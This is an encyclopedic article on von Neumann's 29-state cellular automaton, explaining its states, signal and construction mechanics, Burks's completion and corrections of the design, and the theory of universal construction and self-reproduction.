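# Von Neumann's 29-state cellular automaton and its universal constructor

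## What problem did von Neumann set himself, and how much of the 1966 book is his?

Von Neumann's 29-state cellular automaton is a mathematical model of a machine that builds other machines, including copies of itself. The machine occupies part of an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and all the cells change state together, step by step, under a single rule. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-born mathematician, devised the rule and much of the machine in 1952 and 1953 but did not finish the design. Arthur Burks of the University of Michigan, who had worked with him on computers, completed it and published it in von Neumann's posthumous book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

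A finite automaton is a device with finitely many internal states whose next state depends on its present state and its input. A light switch, the example in *Introduction to and Survey of CA (Polyautomata) Theory*, is a finite automaton with two states. A Turing machine is a finite automaton that reads and writes a tape that can grow without limit. The British mathematician Alan Turing described such machines in the 1930s and proved that one of them, U, is universal. This means that for any Turing machine M, there is a finite program P that makes U compute the same results as M.

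A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells that all update at once. The same rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. In von Neumann's grid, each cell's neighbours are the four cells that share a side with it. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, adds the condition that a blank cell stays blank if all its neighbours are blank, so a pattern that starts finite stays finite. A "machine" in this setting is a finite pattern of cells in an otherwise blank grid. Each cell is a finite automaton with 29 states, but the whole grid is not a finite automaton because it has infinitely many cells.

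### The puzzle and the five questions

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann described a conflict between two observations that both seem obvious. Organisms reproduce, and over evolutionary time they have produced more elaborate organisms, but a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. An automaton that builds another seems to need a full description of its product as well as rules for carrying out the work, so complexity ought to fall with each generation.

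Von Neumann's answer was that there is a minimum number of parts below which an automaton can build only things simpler than itself, and above which it can build things as complex as itself or more so. He guessed that this minimum was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no proper definition of "complication", and thought that nobody would find one before studying some critical examples in detail, much as physicists had long studied simple mechanical and thermal systems before they arrived at the concepts of energy and entropy.

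The self-reproducing machine was to be such an example. Von Neumann opened his manuscript of 1952 with five questions about it:

- (A) Logical universality: can a single automaton perform every logical operation that finite but extendable means allow?
- (B) Constructibility: can one automaton build another from suitable raw materials, and what class of automata can a given one build?
- (C) Construction universality: can a single automaton build every other automaton?
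- (D) Self-reproduction: can an automaton build others exactly like itself, and can it do further work besides?
- (E) Evolution: can the building of automata by automata progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones?

Turing had already settled (A). Von Neumann promised to answer (B), (C) and (D) affirmatively by exhibiting actual designs. He thought (E) was too vague without a definition of "efficiency", and he did not return to it after a few remarks. He said in advance that the designs would prove only that such machines exist, not that they were the best possible or that their assumptions were the weakest possible. This matters for judging the flaws in the manuscript, because even a clumsy machine would prove existence.

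### From floating parts to a grid

Von Neumann's first model of self-reproduction used loose physical parts. Burks named it the kinematic model, after the branch of mechanics that treats motion without forces. Von Neumann gave the fullest account of its parts in three lectures to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in June 1948. Burks reconstructed the lectures from the audience's notes and memories. The model had eight kinds of part. Four handled signals: one passed on a pulse if either of two inputs was active, another only if both were, a third if the first was active and the second was not, and a fourth produced pulses. A rigid girder provided structure. When a pulse arrived, a fusing organ welded two parts together, a cutting organ separated them, and a muscle shrank to zero length, bringing the parts at its ends into contact.

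The constructing machine floats among an unlimited supply of these parts, which Burks pictures drifting at random on the surface of a lake. When a part bumps into the machine's two probes, the machine tests it. A signalling part transmits a pulse, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. The machine keeps the parts it needs and assembles them according to a description on a tape. The tape is a zigzag chain of girders, in which an extra girder at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint for a zero. To reproduce, the machine builds a copy of itself from its own description and then copies the description for the offspring.

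Von Neumann ignored fuel and energy but planned to add them later, perhaps by including a battery in the list of parts. He also took the parts as given. He told his Illinois audience that by doing so one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, which is why organisms consist of the particular molecules they do.

The motion of the parts made the model hard to state rigorously, because it requires exact rules for every encounter between parts, including how a cutting organ finds the joint it is supposed to cut. Burks doubted that the effort would be worthwhile. He thought the movement of the parts was too far from real physics and chemistry to be of interest there, and too far from questions of logic and control to help with those.

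While discussing the kinematic model with von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that a framework of cells would be easier to treat logically and mathematically. On a grid, a machine builds by changing the states of blank cells instead of moving parts. Von Neumann argues similarly in the manuscript that a first attempt should concentrate on logic and leave geometry, kinematics, mechanics, physics and chemistry for later, in about that order. He then made the task harder by requiring every cell to obey the same rule, because a construction in such a uniform medium is a stronger result.

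Von Neumann seems to have begun with a three-dimensional design. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, repeat his colleague Herman Goldstine's recollection that von Neumann bought the largest box of Tinker Toys he could find to put his cells together. Goldstine and the engineer Julian Bigelow showed him that a flat grid would do, and he gave the toys to a colleague's son.

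Burks counts five models: the kinematic, the cellular, and three others. The excitation-threshold-fatigue model would have built each 29-state cell from an element more like a real neuron, which fires when enough inputs are active and then resists firing again for a while. Von Neumann suggested that a neuron with a threshold of two inputs and a fatigue period of six time steps might supply most of the 29 states. The continuous model would have replaced the grid with non-linear partial differential equations of the kind that describe diffusion. Omohundro (1984) later took up the question of whether a cellular automaton can be rigorously built from a smooth system, and remarked that von Neumann had posed it but never answered it.

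The fifth, a probabilistic model of reproduction and evolution, is less certainly von Neumann's. His plan for the manuscript lists the cellular, fatigue and continuous models, and his 1953 Princeton lectures covered those three and the kinematic model. Burks inferred the probabilistic model from von Neumann's remarks on mutation and his interest in automata with random behaviour.

### When he wrote it

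The dates come from letters that Burks printed or quoted in the 1966 book. Von Neumann's widow, Klara, was "quite positive" that he started the manuscript in late September 1952 and worked on it until the middle or later part of 1953. On 28 October 1952 he sent Goldstine the first chapter, with a note that the next would deal with a model of "about 30 states" per cell; either he had not yet fixed the number or he was rounding. A week later he told his publisher that the first chapter was about 40 typewritten pages and that the second might be twice as long. He presented the cellular model at Princeton in March 1953. Burks found little or no sign of work on the manuscript after 1953.

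Some accounts give an earlier date. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), for example, refer to von Neumann's pioneering work in the 1940s in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. That fits the kinematic model, which he was describing by 1948, but the 29-state design belongs to 1952 and 1953. Wolfram dates it to 1952 in *A New Kind of Science*. The idea of a cellular framework is somewhat older. Freitas and Merkle place Ulam's suggestion in the late 1940s, and Ulam described such a framework in a 1950 paper, where he mentioned that he and von Neumann had considered it.

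### What Burks had in hand

Part I of the book is Burks's edited version of the 1949 Illinois lectures. Somebody had taped them so that von Neumann could turn them into a book, but the recording was poor and has since been lost. The typescript made from it had gaps and unintelligible passages, especially where von Neumann had been writing on the blackboard. Burks worked from this typescript, von Neumann's outline and notes taken by two members of the audience. He often had to supply his own wording, so even passages without an editorial mark may not be von Neumann's exact words.

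Part II, on the cellular model, rests on much better material. Von Neumann wrote the first draft himself, with two finished chapters and a long, incomplete third that Burks divided into Chapters 3 and 4. The draft breaks off before the tape unit, the part of the machine that reads and writes its stored description, is complete. Its notation was very bare. Von Neumann called the two main units "A" and "B" and gave his figures no titles.

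Square brackets mark Burks's commentary and additions, and all of Chapter 5 is his. He also corrected minor slips, expanded the labels and moved von Neumann's remarks on the figures into the text without marking the changes. Of the 56 figures, 25 are von Neumann's. Burks replaced the last six sections of the manuscript, which were together about as long as the printed Chapter 3, with a summary. Those sections were mainly calculations of signal delays, most of them wrong because they relied on earlier mistakes about size.

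It is still fairly clear who did what. Von Neumann devised the 29 states and their rule, the overall plan for universal construction and self-reproduction, the basic components and most of the tape unit. The constructing arm, the double line of cells with which the machine builds at a distance, is also essentially his. Burks found its design in four pages of rough notes that accompanied the manuscript, and modified it slightly. He also finished the tape unit, showed how to lay out any Turing machine on the grid, sketched the unit that directs construction, and combined the parts into a self-reproducing machine.

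### The errors and their repair

Von Neumann was working out the design as he wrote, and later parts used components from earlier ones, so a small mistake could lead to larger ones. The most consequential mistake was in measuring components of the tape unit. Signals within this unit share a channel, and each has its own code of pulses, which "pulsers" send and "decoders" recognise. One stretch of the channel held 4 pulsers and 26 decoders. Von Neumann took each of the 30 to be 7 cells high and put a blank row between neighbours, which gives 30 × 7 + 29 = 239 cells. But a decoder for the codes he had chosen is 10 or 11 cells high, so the total is at least 4 × 7 + 26 × 10 + 29 = 317.

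The extra height took space from the adjacent area, which von Neumann needed for delays. Certain start signals had to wait roughly 2,000 time steps, and he planned to send each along a winding path of 68 × 29 = 1,972 cells, at one step per cell. The channel's true height left only 45 rows for each path, or 1,305 cells. Burks offered several remedies. One was to extend the delay area. Another was to alternate ordinary cells with cells that hold a pulse for two steps, which raises the average delay to one and a half steps per cell. A third used two repeating circuits with periods of 41 and 47 steps. Since these numbers have no common factor, the circuits first coincide after 41 × 47 = 1,927 steps, and the coincidence serves as the delayed signal.

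A second fault was a collision between signals. Let n be the number of the tape cell that the machine is reading. To move along the tape, the unit must run a certain pulse generator for about 6n steps, so a generator that has to stop at time T must start at about T − 6n. The signal that leads to the stop takes very roughly 1,200 steps to travel round the unit, so it must set out at about T − 1,200. When n is near 200, these two times are close, and the start and stop signals enter the same stretch of channel together. Their pulses can then combine into a third code and set off the wrong component.

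Burks gave two solutions. The machine can avoid the first 250 tape cells, but then the tape unit has to be 337 cells wide instead of 87, and almost all of the added area stays blank. Alternatively, the two signals can take separate routes, using a "crossing organ" that J. E. Gorman designed to carry one line of pulses across another in the plane. The crossing organ works only if pulses are already circulating in it, but the constructor builds its products at rest, so each crossing organ needs a small extra device to start it after construction. Burks called the first solution inelegant and the second rather complicated.

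Burks preferred a third course, operating the tape with von Neumann's own double-line arm. The pulse sequences then have a fixed length however far away the tape cell is, so the apparatus for timing 6n steps becomes unnecessary. Burks speculated that von Neumann must have seen this himself and would have rewritten the later chapters if he had found the time.

Burks judged all the errors correctable, and his reasons are sound. The mistakes he describes are in the layout and timing of particular components and don't affect the 29-state rule or the general plan. Von Neumann wanted only to prove that a self-reproducing machine exists on the grid, so any working tape unit is enough, even a clumsy one.

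Chapter 5 still does not give a complete design. For the constructing unit, which directs construction, Burks gave the procedure it must follow and the principles for turning that procedure into cells, and argued that a workable unit therefore exists. James Thatcher, whom Burks thanked for his help, gave complete designs for both the constructing unit and the universal constructor in "Universality in the von Neumann Cellular Model", a 100-page Michigan report of 1965 that Burks later included in his collection *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970). Thatcher also designed a tape control that uses a variant of the simpler double-line method.

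## How do cells with 29 states carry signals, build and read?

Every component of these machines, from a plain wire to the tape unit, is a pattern of cells that follow one rule. The rule covers all 29⁵ (about 20.5 million) combinations of states that a cell and its four neighbours can be in. It is much simpler than a list of these combinations, because the states form five groups and each group's behaviour can be described in a few sentences.

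| Group | What the states record | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unexcitable (U) | the cell is blank | 1 |
| Ordinary transmission | four directions, each quiet or active | 8 |
| Special transmission | four directions, each quiet or active | 8 |
| Confluent | quiet or active now, and quiet or active at the next step | 4 |
| Sensitized | how much of a building code has arrived | 8 |

### Carrying signals

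A transmission cell carries pulses in one direction, either right, up, left or down. It is active when it holds a pulse and quiet otherwise. It becomes active one step after a pulse arrives on any of the three sides it does not point to, and goes quiet if no pulse arrives. The pulse must come from a transmission cell of the same kind that points at it, or from a confluent cell. One pulse is enough, so a transmission cell where several lines meet acts as an OR gate.

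A confluent cell acts as an "and", sending out a pulse only if all the ordinary transmission cells that point at it are active at the same time. The pulse leaves after two steps instead of one and goes to every neighbouring transmission cell that does not point at the confluent cell, but it cannot activate another confluent cell. If only one line leads in, the cell works as a fork with up to three branches. The branches may be ordinary or special, so confluent cells are also where ordinary pulses give rise to special ones.

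Both kinds of cell take input from whichever neighbours point at them. They do not store input directions, which saves many states. Von Neumann considered an "and" cell with one fixed output side and two fixed input sides. There are 12 ways to choose the sides, and each would need a quiet and an active state, making 24 states. A directionless confluent cell did the same work with two states, which he later raised to four to get the longer delay. But a confluent cell sends pulses out on every free side, so the designer often has to insulate it with an adjacent blank cell, which its pulses do not affect.

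### Building and destroying cells

A blank cell stays blank until an active transmission cell, ordinary or special, points at it. That first pulse puts the cell into the first sensitized state. From then on the cell changes at every step, and each step adds a binary digit to its code: 1 if a pulse arrives, 0 if none does. After three or four digits the cell becomes a working cell, always a quiet one. These are the full codes, including the first pulse:

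| Pulse sequence | Resulting cell |
|---|---|
| 10000 | ordinary, pointing right |
| 10001 | ordinary, pointing up |
| 1001 | ordinary, pointing left |
| 1010 | ordinary, pointing down |
| 1011 | special, pointing right |
| 1100 | special, pointing up |
| 1101 | special, pointing left |
| 1110 | special, pointing down |
| 1111 | confluent |

There are nine kinds of working cell, but three digits after the first pulse can distinguish only eight. Von Neumann therefore added a fourth digit to one of the codes, 000. The eight sensitized states correspond to the incomplete codes: no digits yet, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and 000.

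The sequence 1111 turns a blank cell into a quiet confluent cell. The first pulse puts the cell in the sensitized state with no digits, the second moves it to the state for 1, and the third to the state for 11. The fourth completes 111, the code for the confluent state. The pulses can come from different sides. In an example from Burks, one neighbour supplies 1101 and another supplies 1010. A pulse from either counts as a 1, so together they make 1111.

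Since a missing pulse counts as a 0, the digits have to arrive at consecutive steps. The blank state and the first sensitized state must also differ, because when no pulse arrives, a blank cell has to stay blank, while a sensitized cell has to count a 0 and move to its next state.

A small pattern in von Neumann's book shows how construction works. Four cells in a square, one of them confluent, form a loop that a pulse takes five steps to go round. The loop holds the sequence 10000 and sends a copy to the right on every circuit. One copy builds a right-pointing cell in the first blank space, and the next copy runs through that cell and builds another beyond it. The line grows for ever, by one cell every six steps.

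Destruction takes a single pulse and a single step:

- An active special transmission cell destroys the ordinary transmission cell or confluent cell it points at.
- An active ordinary transmission cell destroys the special transmission cell it points at.
- Pulses from confluent cells destroy nothing, and they build nothing either.

The target becomes blank regardless of any other pulses that reach it at that moment, but a pulse it already holds still goes out. A pulse can destroy the target even from the side the target points to, so an ordinary cell and a special cell that face each other can destroy each other in the same step.

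A machine must be able to destroy cells to build some patterns. Suppose it has to fill a three-by-three block of cells from outside. Pulses can reach the middle cell only through one of the outer cells, which must be a transmission cell pointing inwards until the middle cell is built. If the plan calls for a different state for that outer cell, the machine must then blank it and build it again.

Destruction is also the reason for having two kinds of transmission cell. A transmission cell must pass on pulses of its own kind, so only pulses of another kind can destroy it. Von Neumann at first meant special pulses to do all the building, but he found that both kinds could build equally well and that he needed the special ones only for destruction.

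### Making a sequence from one pulse

The building codes need pulses at exact steps. A pulser produces them from a single pulse by sending copies of it along several routes that take different times and then rejoin.

On a square grid, no pulser of this kind could produce 1111 if every cell took one step to pass on a pulse. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move to a neighbouring cell changes the colour, so two routes between the same two cells always differ in length by an even number. Pulses that set out together could therefore never arrive one step apart. Von Neumann saw three remedies: changing the shape of the grid, lengthening the codes so that their pulses always lie an even distance apart, which would take more sensitized states, or adding an element with one extra step of delay. He chose the third and used the confluent cell as the delay element, which required two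 more states.

The pulser for 111 shows the effect. Here C is a confluent cell, a dot is a blank cell and the arrows are ordinary transmission cells:

```
        ·  →  →  →  →  →   out
  in    →  C  →  C  →  C
```

The pulse can turn upwards at any of the three confluent cells. Each route is seven cells long, but the first passes through one confluent cell, the second through two and the third through three. Each confluent cell adds one step of delay, so the pulses come out 8, 9 and 10 steps after the input. (The 1966 book gives 9, 10 and 11, which Burks corrected three years later.) For a sequence with gaps, the designer adds two steps to a route with a small detour, or one step with another confluent cell. Von Neumann could lay out a pulser for any sequence this way.

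A decoder does the reverse. It sends copies of an incoming sequence along several routes that meet at confluent cells, so that a pulse comes out only if the input had pulses in all the required places. Extra pulses in the gaps do not block the output, so the decoder for 10101 also responds to 11101, 10111 and 11111. A machine needs some form of "not" to reject these.

### Negation without a "not" element

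None of the 29 states is a "not" element. Transmission and confluent cells all give a quiet output when their inputs are quiet, so no combination of them can produce a pulse in response to the absence of one. Burks gives two reasons for leaving the element out: it would add more states (eight, by von Neumann's estimate), and it would be active whenever nothing reached it. The second reason is more serious, because a half-built machine containing such cells would start sending pulses during its construction, and those pulses could build or destroy cells nearby. Von Neumann thought he could overcome this objection, but he needed construction and destruction anyway, and together they already provide negation.

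Suppose that signal A should get through only if signal B is absent. The designer runs A's line through a confluent cell and lets B trigger a pulser for 11111, whose output reaches the same cell as special pulses. The first pulse destroys the confluent cell. The other four form the code for building a confluent cell, 1111, so they restore it, and any pulse of A that arrives in the meantime is lost. Stray pulses from A don't disrupt the rebuilding, because they can only turn a 0 into a 1 and the code contains no 0s.

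The same method clears a memory. A five-step loop can store one bit by holding 11111 indefinitely, and a burst of 11111 from outside wipes the loop and leaves it ready for use. A recogniser, which responds to only one exact sequence, combines a decoder with a breaker of this kind. A pulse in a place that should be empty sets off the breaker, which stops the decoder's output from getting out.

### Sharing a line

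Wires on a flat grid can't pass over one another. Von Neumann gives the example of five points, each connected to all the others; in the plane, at least two of the lines must cross. A special crossing state would have solved the problem, but building it would have required more sensitized states. He instead used a coded channel, a single line that carries many signals in turn.

Burks describes a channel with three inputs. It uses the six sequences 11100, 11010, 11001, 10110, 10101 and 10011, two for each signal. A pulse at the second input makes a pulser send 11010 down the line. At the far end, the matching decoder triggers another pulser, which sends 10101 down the same line and sets off the decoders at the second signal's outputs. Because each signal has two codes, the inputs and outputs can stand in any order along the line.

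Plain decoders are enough here because all six codes, chosen by von Neumann's method, begin with a pulse and contain exactly three pulses. One code could set off another's decoder only if its three pulses fell on the three places that the decoder tests. The first pulses would then coincide, and the codes would be the same. For codes of length m with k pulses, the method gives as many codes as there are ways to place k − 1 pulses in m − 1 positions. For m = 5 and k = 3 that makes six, so Burks's example uses them all.

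The guarantee holds only for one signal at a time. If 11010 follows 11100 without a pause, they form 1110011010, which contains the third signal, 11001, and sets off its decoder. The collision in von Neumann's tape unit was a fault of this type.

### One advance of the constructing arm

One line of the constructing arm consists of special cells and the other of ordinary cells. At the arm's head the last ordinary cell points at the special line. The machine sends pulses down the two lines alternately and so has both kinds available at the far end, where it needs them to destroy cells of either kind. The head looks like this before it advances one cell to the right, with double arrows for special cells:

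```
  ⇒  ⇒  ·
  →  ↑  ·
```

| Line | Pulses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Special | 1110 | builds ⇓ in the upper blank cell |
| Special | 1101 | passes through ⇓ and builds ⇐ in the lower blank cell |
| Special | 1 | passes through both and destroys ↑ |
| Special | 10000 | builds → where ↑ was |
| Ordinary | 1 | destroys ⇐ |
| Ordinary | 10001 | builds ↑ in its place |
| Ordinary | 1 | passes through ↑ and destroys ⇓ |
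| Ordinary | 1011 | builds ⇒ in its place |

After the special pulses the head consists of ⇒ ⇒ ⇓ above → → ⇐. After the ordinary pulses it has its old shape again, one cell further on:

```
  ⇒  ⇒  ⇒
  →  →  ↑
```

The whole advance takes 25 digits, however long the arm is. With a single line, the machine would have to convert the whole line from ordinary to special cells, or back, each time it needed the other kind of pulse at the far end. Von Neumann's earlier procedure worked this way, which is why his tape unit had to time about 6n steps at tape cell n. With the double line, the longest operation the machine needs takes 47 digits.

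The arm builds as it withdraws. Each time it moves back one cell, it vacates two cells and leaves them in the quiet states the plan requires.

### Reading and writing the tape

The tape is a row of cells in which a blank cell stands for zero and an ordinary cell pointing down stands for one. In Burks's simplified method, a double-line arm runs above the tape and a return line runs below it. In this sketch each t is a tape cell, and n is the one that the machine is reading:

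```
  →  →  →  ↓
  ⇒  ⇒  ⇒  ↓
  t  t  t  n  t
  ←  ←  ←  ←
```

To read a tape cell, the machine sends 10101 along the top line. The sequence turns down at the end of the line and enters the cell. If the cell holds a one, it is already a piece of wire that points down, so all of 10101 passes through and comes back along the bottom line. If the cell is blank, which means zero, the first four digits, 1010, are used up because they are the code that builds a cell pointing down, and only the last 1 passes through and returns.

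Telling these replies apart requires negation, because 10101 also contains a single pulse. The discriminator in von Neumann's book, 10 cells wide and 14 high, sends the reply both to a decoder for 10101 and along a slower path to a second output. A single pulse does not affect the decoder and emerges from the second output after 40 steps. The full sequence sets off the decoder, which signals a one after 25 steps and triggers a burst of 11111. The burst breaks the slower path just as the sequence gets there, so nothing comes out of the second output.

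Reading leaves the tape cell pointing down whether it held a zero or a one, so a zero becomes a one. The machine corrects this when it moves the reading loop to the next cell, and it can write a new value at the same time. There are four such operations, since the loop can lengthen or shorten and the cell can end up as a zero or a one.

To leave a one and lengthen the loop, the machine sends four bursts of pulses, alternately special and ordinary. The first, 1111011110110111001, replaces the cell above the tape cell and then the tape cell itself with ⇓, turns the cell below into ⇒, and builds a new ← under the next tape cell. The second burst turns the first three back into ordinary cells, leaving the tape cell pointing down, which represents a one. The last two bursts move the head of the arm one column to the right. The machine makes all its changes to the return line through the tape cell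 before giving that cell its final value, so it disturbs no other cell of the tape.

Two pulsers are enough for each of the four operations, one for each line of the arm. With a ninth pulser for 10101 and the discriminator, the machine can read, write and move along the tape. Pulses have to travel out to a cell and back, so reading takes longer the further along the tape the cell is.

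## What does universal construction mean, and how does it relate to computation?

Question (C), whether one automaton can build every other, has no clear answer until "every other" is limited to a defined class. In the 1966 book, Burks limited it to initially quiescent automata. Each is a finite block of cells, and each cell is blank, a quiet transmission cell or a quiet confluent cell, which allows ten states per cell. Such a block does nothing until a pulse enters from outside, so a half-finished one cannot disturb its own construction.

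According to the fuller version of the theorem that Burks gave in 1969, one fixed, initially quiescent machine can build any initially quiescent automaton whose coded description is on the machine's tape. It can then attach a tape with any specified contents to the new automaton and start it.

The universal constructor is one fixed machine, and only its tape changes from product to product. Building a single given product is easy, because two rows of transmission cells, with the right ones active at the start, can feed the constructing arm exactly the pulses that the product requires. But every new product needs new rows. The theorem assumes that the building site is blank, that a clear path leads to it and that no other machine interferes.

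### The description and the algorithm

The description starts with a period. Four numbers follow, each with a comma after it: the distances x and y from the constructor to the lower left corner of the site, and the width α and height β of the product. The states of all the cells come next, then a final period. The description uses an alphabet of 14 characters: zero, one, comma, period and the ten cell states. Four binary digits give 16 possible codes for these characters. Burks leaves out 0000 so that the machine can tell a character from blank tape. He adds a fifth digit as a marker that the machine uses to keep its place.

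Numbers are written as strings of "one" characters. Burks specifies n + 1 characters for the number n, but his algorithm works only with n, because it counts off the height two characters at a time and the height is always even (the designer adds a blank row if necessary).

The machine then works as follows:

1. It extends the arm x + 2 steps to the right and y + β steps up, to the top left corner of the site.
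2. It advances the arm α − 2 steps to the right, withdraws it by the same number of steps, and then moves it down two steps. Each step back or down leaves two finished cells. The machine repeats this β/2 times, completing two rows each time.
3. It sends a pulse from below into the lower left cell, which starts the product.
4. It withdraws the arm y steps down and x + 2 steps to the left, leaving blank cells behind.

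The sweep is two steps shorter than the width of the site because the vertical part of the arm already occupies the two leftmost columns. The steps down fill those columns.

Suppose the constructor builds a block 4 cells wide and 2 high. At that height, the arm needs one sweep. It advances two steps, leaves four finished cells over its two steps back, and leaves the other four over its two steps down. The states of these eight cells occupy 8 × 5 = 40 cells of tape. The two periods, four commas and six tallies for width and height take another 60, and each unit of distance to the site adds five. Burks acknowledged that the code could be improved.

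The digits of a character come back from the tape at long intervals, but in a building code they must arrive at consecutive steps. One of Burks's solutions stores the four digits in four repeating circuits. A single signal then releases them through different delays, so they come out one step apart.

### How a machine can carry its own description

If the constructor's tape holds a description of the constructor, the constructor builds a second constructor with a blank tape. This is not yet self-reproduction, because the offspring can't build anything without a description.

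Adding the tape to the description does not help, because a description of machine and tape together would have to be longer than itself. In von Neumann's format, a machine of α × β cells needs αβ + 6 numbers, αβ + 5 commas and a period, so its description takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells, more than twice as many as the machine.

Von Neumann's answer was to use the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. It then has to cover only the machine, because copying takes care of the tape. His Illinois lectures of 1949 divide the work among three units. Here φ(X) stands for the description of any machine X:

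- The constructor A builds X from φ(X), using up the description as it goes.
- The copier B turns one φ(X) into two.
- The controller C makes B copy φ(X), makes A build X from one of the copies, ties the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

Now let X be A + B + C. The machine (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), although none of A, B and C can reproduce by itself. The argument isn't circular, because the designs of A, B and C do not depend on which X they will handle.

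Burks noticed that this version leaves the parent without a description, since A has used up one copy and the offspring has taken the other. A third copy solves the problem. The grid version avoids it because the tape unit restores what it reads. Burks's modified constructor builds the product and copies onto the product's tape whatever contents the parent's tape lists for it. If the parent's tape lists none, the constructor copies the product's description instead, and then starts the product. The constructor reproduces itself when its tape holds its own description.

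The offspring also needs room. Each machine builds its offspring at the same distance and in the same direction from itself, so no two machines in the line overlap as long as that shift is large enough to clear the machine and its tape. A parent that builds more than one offspring has to change the shift each time, or building the second would destroy the first.

Von Neumann's constructor works from a description on a tape instead of copying a machine directly, because inspecting a cell means sending pulses into it, and pulses can set off a working machine and change it during the inspection. The cells of a tape stay quiet. He also thought it very likely that direct copying would lead to contradictions like Richard's paradox, in which a phrase seems to define a function different from every function that a phrase can define. He was too pessimistic about at least some machines. Cotler and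 colleagues mention small loops, designed by Ibáñez and others, that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

### Inherited changes and question (E)

The tape can describe more than the reproducing machinery. If it holds φ(A + B + C + D), where D is any other device, the offspring includes D and the full description. Von Neumann compared this to a gene, which reproduces itself and also brings about the production of certain enzymes. He then asked what happens if one element somewhere changes at random:

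| Place of the change | Usual result |
|---|---|
| A, B or C | the machine fails to reproduce fully |
| description of A, B or C | the offspring differs from the parent and is sterile |
| description of D | the offspring has a changed device D′ and passes it on |

A change to the description of D is heritable because the machine both builds D′ from the altered passage and copies that passage for the next generation. A change to D alone would normally not be inherited, since nothing copies D itself. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal, although the proportion must depend on how much of the description is devoted to D. He suggested making heritable mutation part of the definition of self-reproduction, to exclude growing crystals.

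This partly answers question (E), whether construction can progress from simpler to more complicated types. A constructor can build a machine larger than itself, such as a constructor with a universal computer attached. But the plan for the larger machine must already be on the tape. Von Neumann granted that a description is as complex as the thing it describes, so evolution would need a supply of new descriptions.

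The grid's rule is deterministic, so random changes have to come from outside it. Von Neumann mentioned devices that would alter a machine's description in response to stimuli the machine had received. He also thought that collisions between spreading populations might act as a form of natural selection. But the fact that changes can be inherited does not show that any sequence of them leads to better machines.

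### Constructor and computer

The universal constructor and the universal computer both consist of a finite control and the same kind of tape unit. The constructor's control also sends pulses into a second arm, but the computer builds and destroys cells too, because that is how it writes on its tape. If the computer puts its answer on a fresh tape, its output is a row of cells, each in one of two states, while the constructor's output is a rectangle of cells, each in one of ten states. Burks concluded that computation and construction are similar activities on this grid.

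"Universal" means different things for computers and constructors. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* (2006), points out that a universal computer can reproduce the behaviour of every other computer. A universal constructor can build everything in a stated class, but by definition it need not imitate other constructors. It must also consist of the same parts as its products and obey the same rules, whereas a Turing machine's head can be unlike the symbols on its tape.

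Burks also saw that self-reproduction can be trivial. If cells have only two states, zero and one, and a cell becomes one whenever a neighbour is one, then a single cell in state one "reproduces" in all its neighbours. He therefore required the self-reproducing machine to be a universal computer as well, and proved that the 29-state grid contains such a machine. In the proof, he attached a universal computer to the modified constructor, in place of D, and put the description of the combination on the tape.

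This requirement guarantees that the machine is complex, but the cell rule could still do the copying. According to Cotler and colleagues, it does so in a one-dimensional "universal self-replicator" designed by Smith. Von Neumann's rule has no step that copies structures, so the copying has to come from the machine's organisation. Christopher Langton later objected that self-reproduction does not require universal computation.

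### Patterns that no machine can build

The theorem covers only initially quiescent automata. Some other patterns, such as a loop of active transmission cells, can also be built, but some cannot. Burks's simplest example of an unbuildable pattern is a cell in the first sensitized state with quiet confluent cells on all sides. A blank cell enters that state only when a neighbouring transmission cell sends it a pulse. That neighbour would have to be confluent one step later, and no cell can change that fast. The pattern can therefore exist only if somebody puts it on the grid at time zero. The mathematician Edward Moore called such patterns Garden-of-Eden configurations.

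Every Garden-of-Eden pattern is unbuildable, but some unbuildable patterns are not Gardens of Eden. One example is the same ring with the sensitized state 000 in the middle. This pattern can exist at time 3, because the previous example turns into it after three steps without pulses. But no machine can build it. The middle cell reaches 000 four steps after a neighbouring transmission cell sends the first pulse, and that neighbour would need at least five steps to become confluent, one for its destruction and four for the code 1111. The pattern can therefore appear only at times 0 to 3, as a remnant of the initial configuration.

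Some other patterns cannot be constructed because of timing. In a wide blank area, an arm could build and activate an ordinary cell and a special cell that face each other, but they would destroy each other before it could withdraw. The same pair illustrates a theorem of Moore and John Myhill. In a broad class of cellular automata that includes von Neumann's, Garden-of-Eden patterns exist exactly when different patterns can have the same successor, taking their surroundings into account. The facing pair and a blank area are such patterns, because both have a blank area as their successor.

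These exceptions do not weaken the answers to von Neumann's questions. The universal computer and the universal constructor both have initially quiescent designs.

### Does universal computation guarantee self-reproduction?

Von Neumann's machine relies on the computing power of its grid, but Cotler and colleagues proved in October 2025 that some cellular automata support universal computation without supporting self-reproduction.

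A cellular automaton can be universal in two senses. It is locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine in a bounded region that grows with the amount of tape in use. The procedures that translate the Turing machine into cells and back must be simple enough that they don't do the computing themselves. A cellular automaton is globally universal if it can simulate every cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension, translating block by block so that neighbouring regions stay neighbours.

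They have no full definition of non-trivial self-reproduction, so they use a condition that any such definition should imply. A pattern in a bounded region must go through at least two different stages, and the number of copies must grow without limit from a starting arrangement that is simple outside some finite area. Copies may be rotated or reflected and may be at different stages.

This test is lenient. Burks's spreading cell passes it on a square grid if cells in state one stay in that state. The ones form a growing diamond, and the two-stage pattern "zero now, one next" occurs along its edge in 4 places, then 8, then 12, and so on. The leniency strengthens a negative result, because an automaton that fails this test would also fail any stricter one.

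The automaton that fails it is one-dimensional. Each cell holds a tape symbol and may also hold a Turing machine head and an arrow. When a head moves, it leaves behind an arrow showing which way it went. Heads halt when they become adjacent. A head's own trail always points towards it, so an arrow pointing away from it must be another head's. A head also halts if the cell it is about to enter has such an arrow. Cotler and colleagues call these "non-talking heads".

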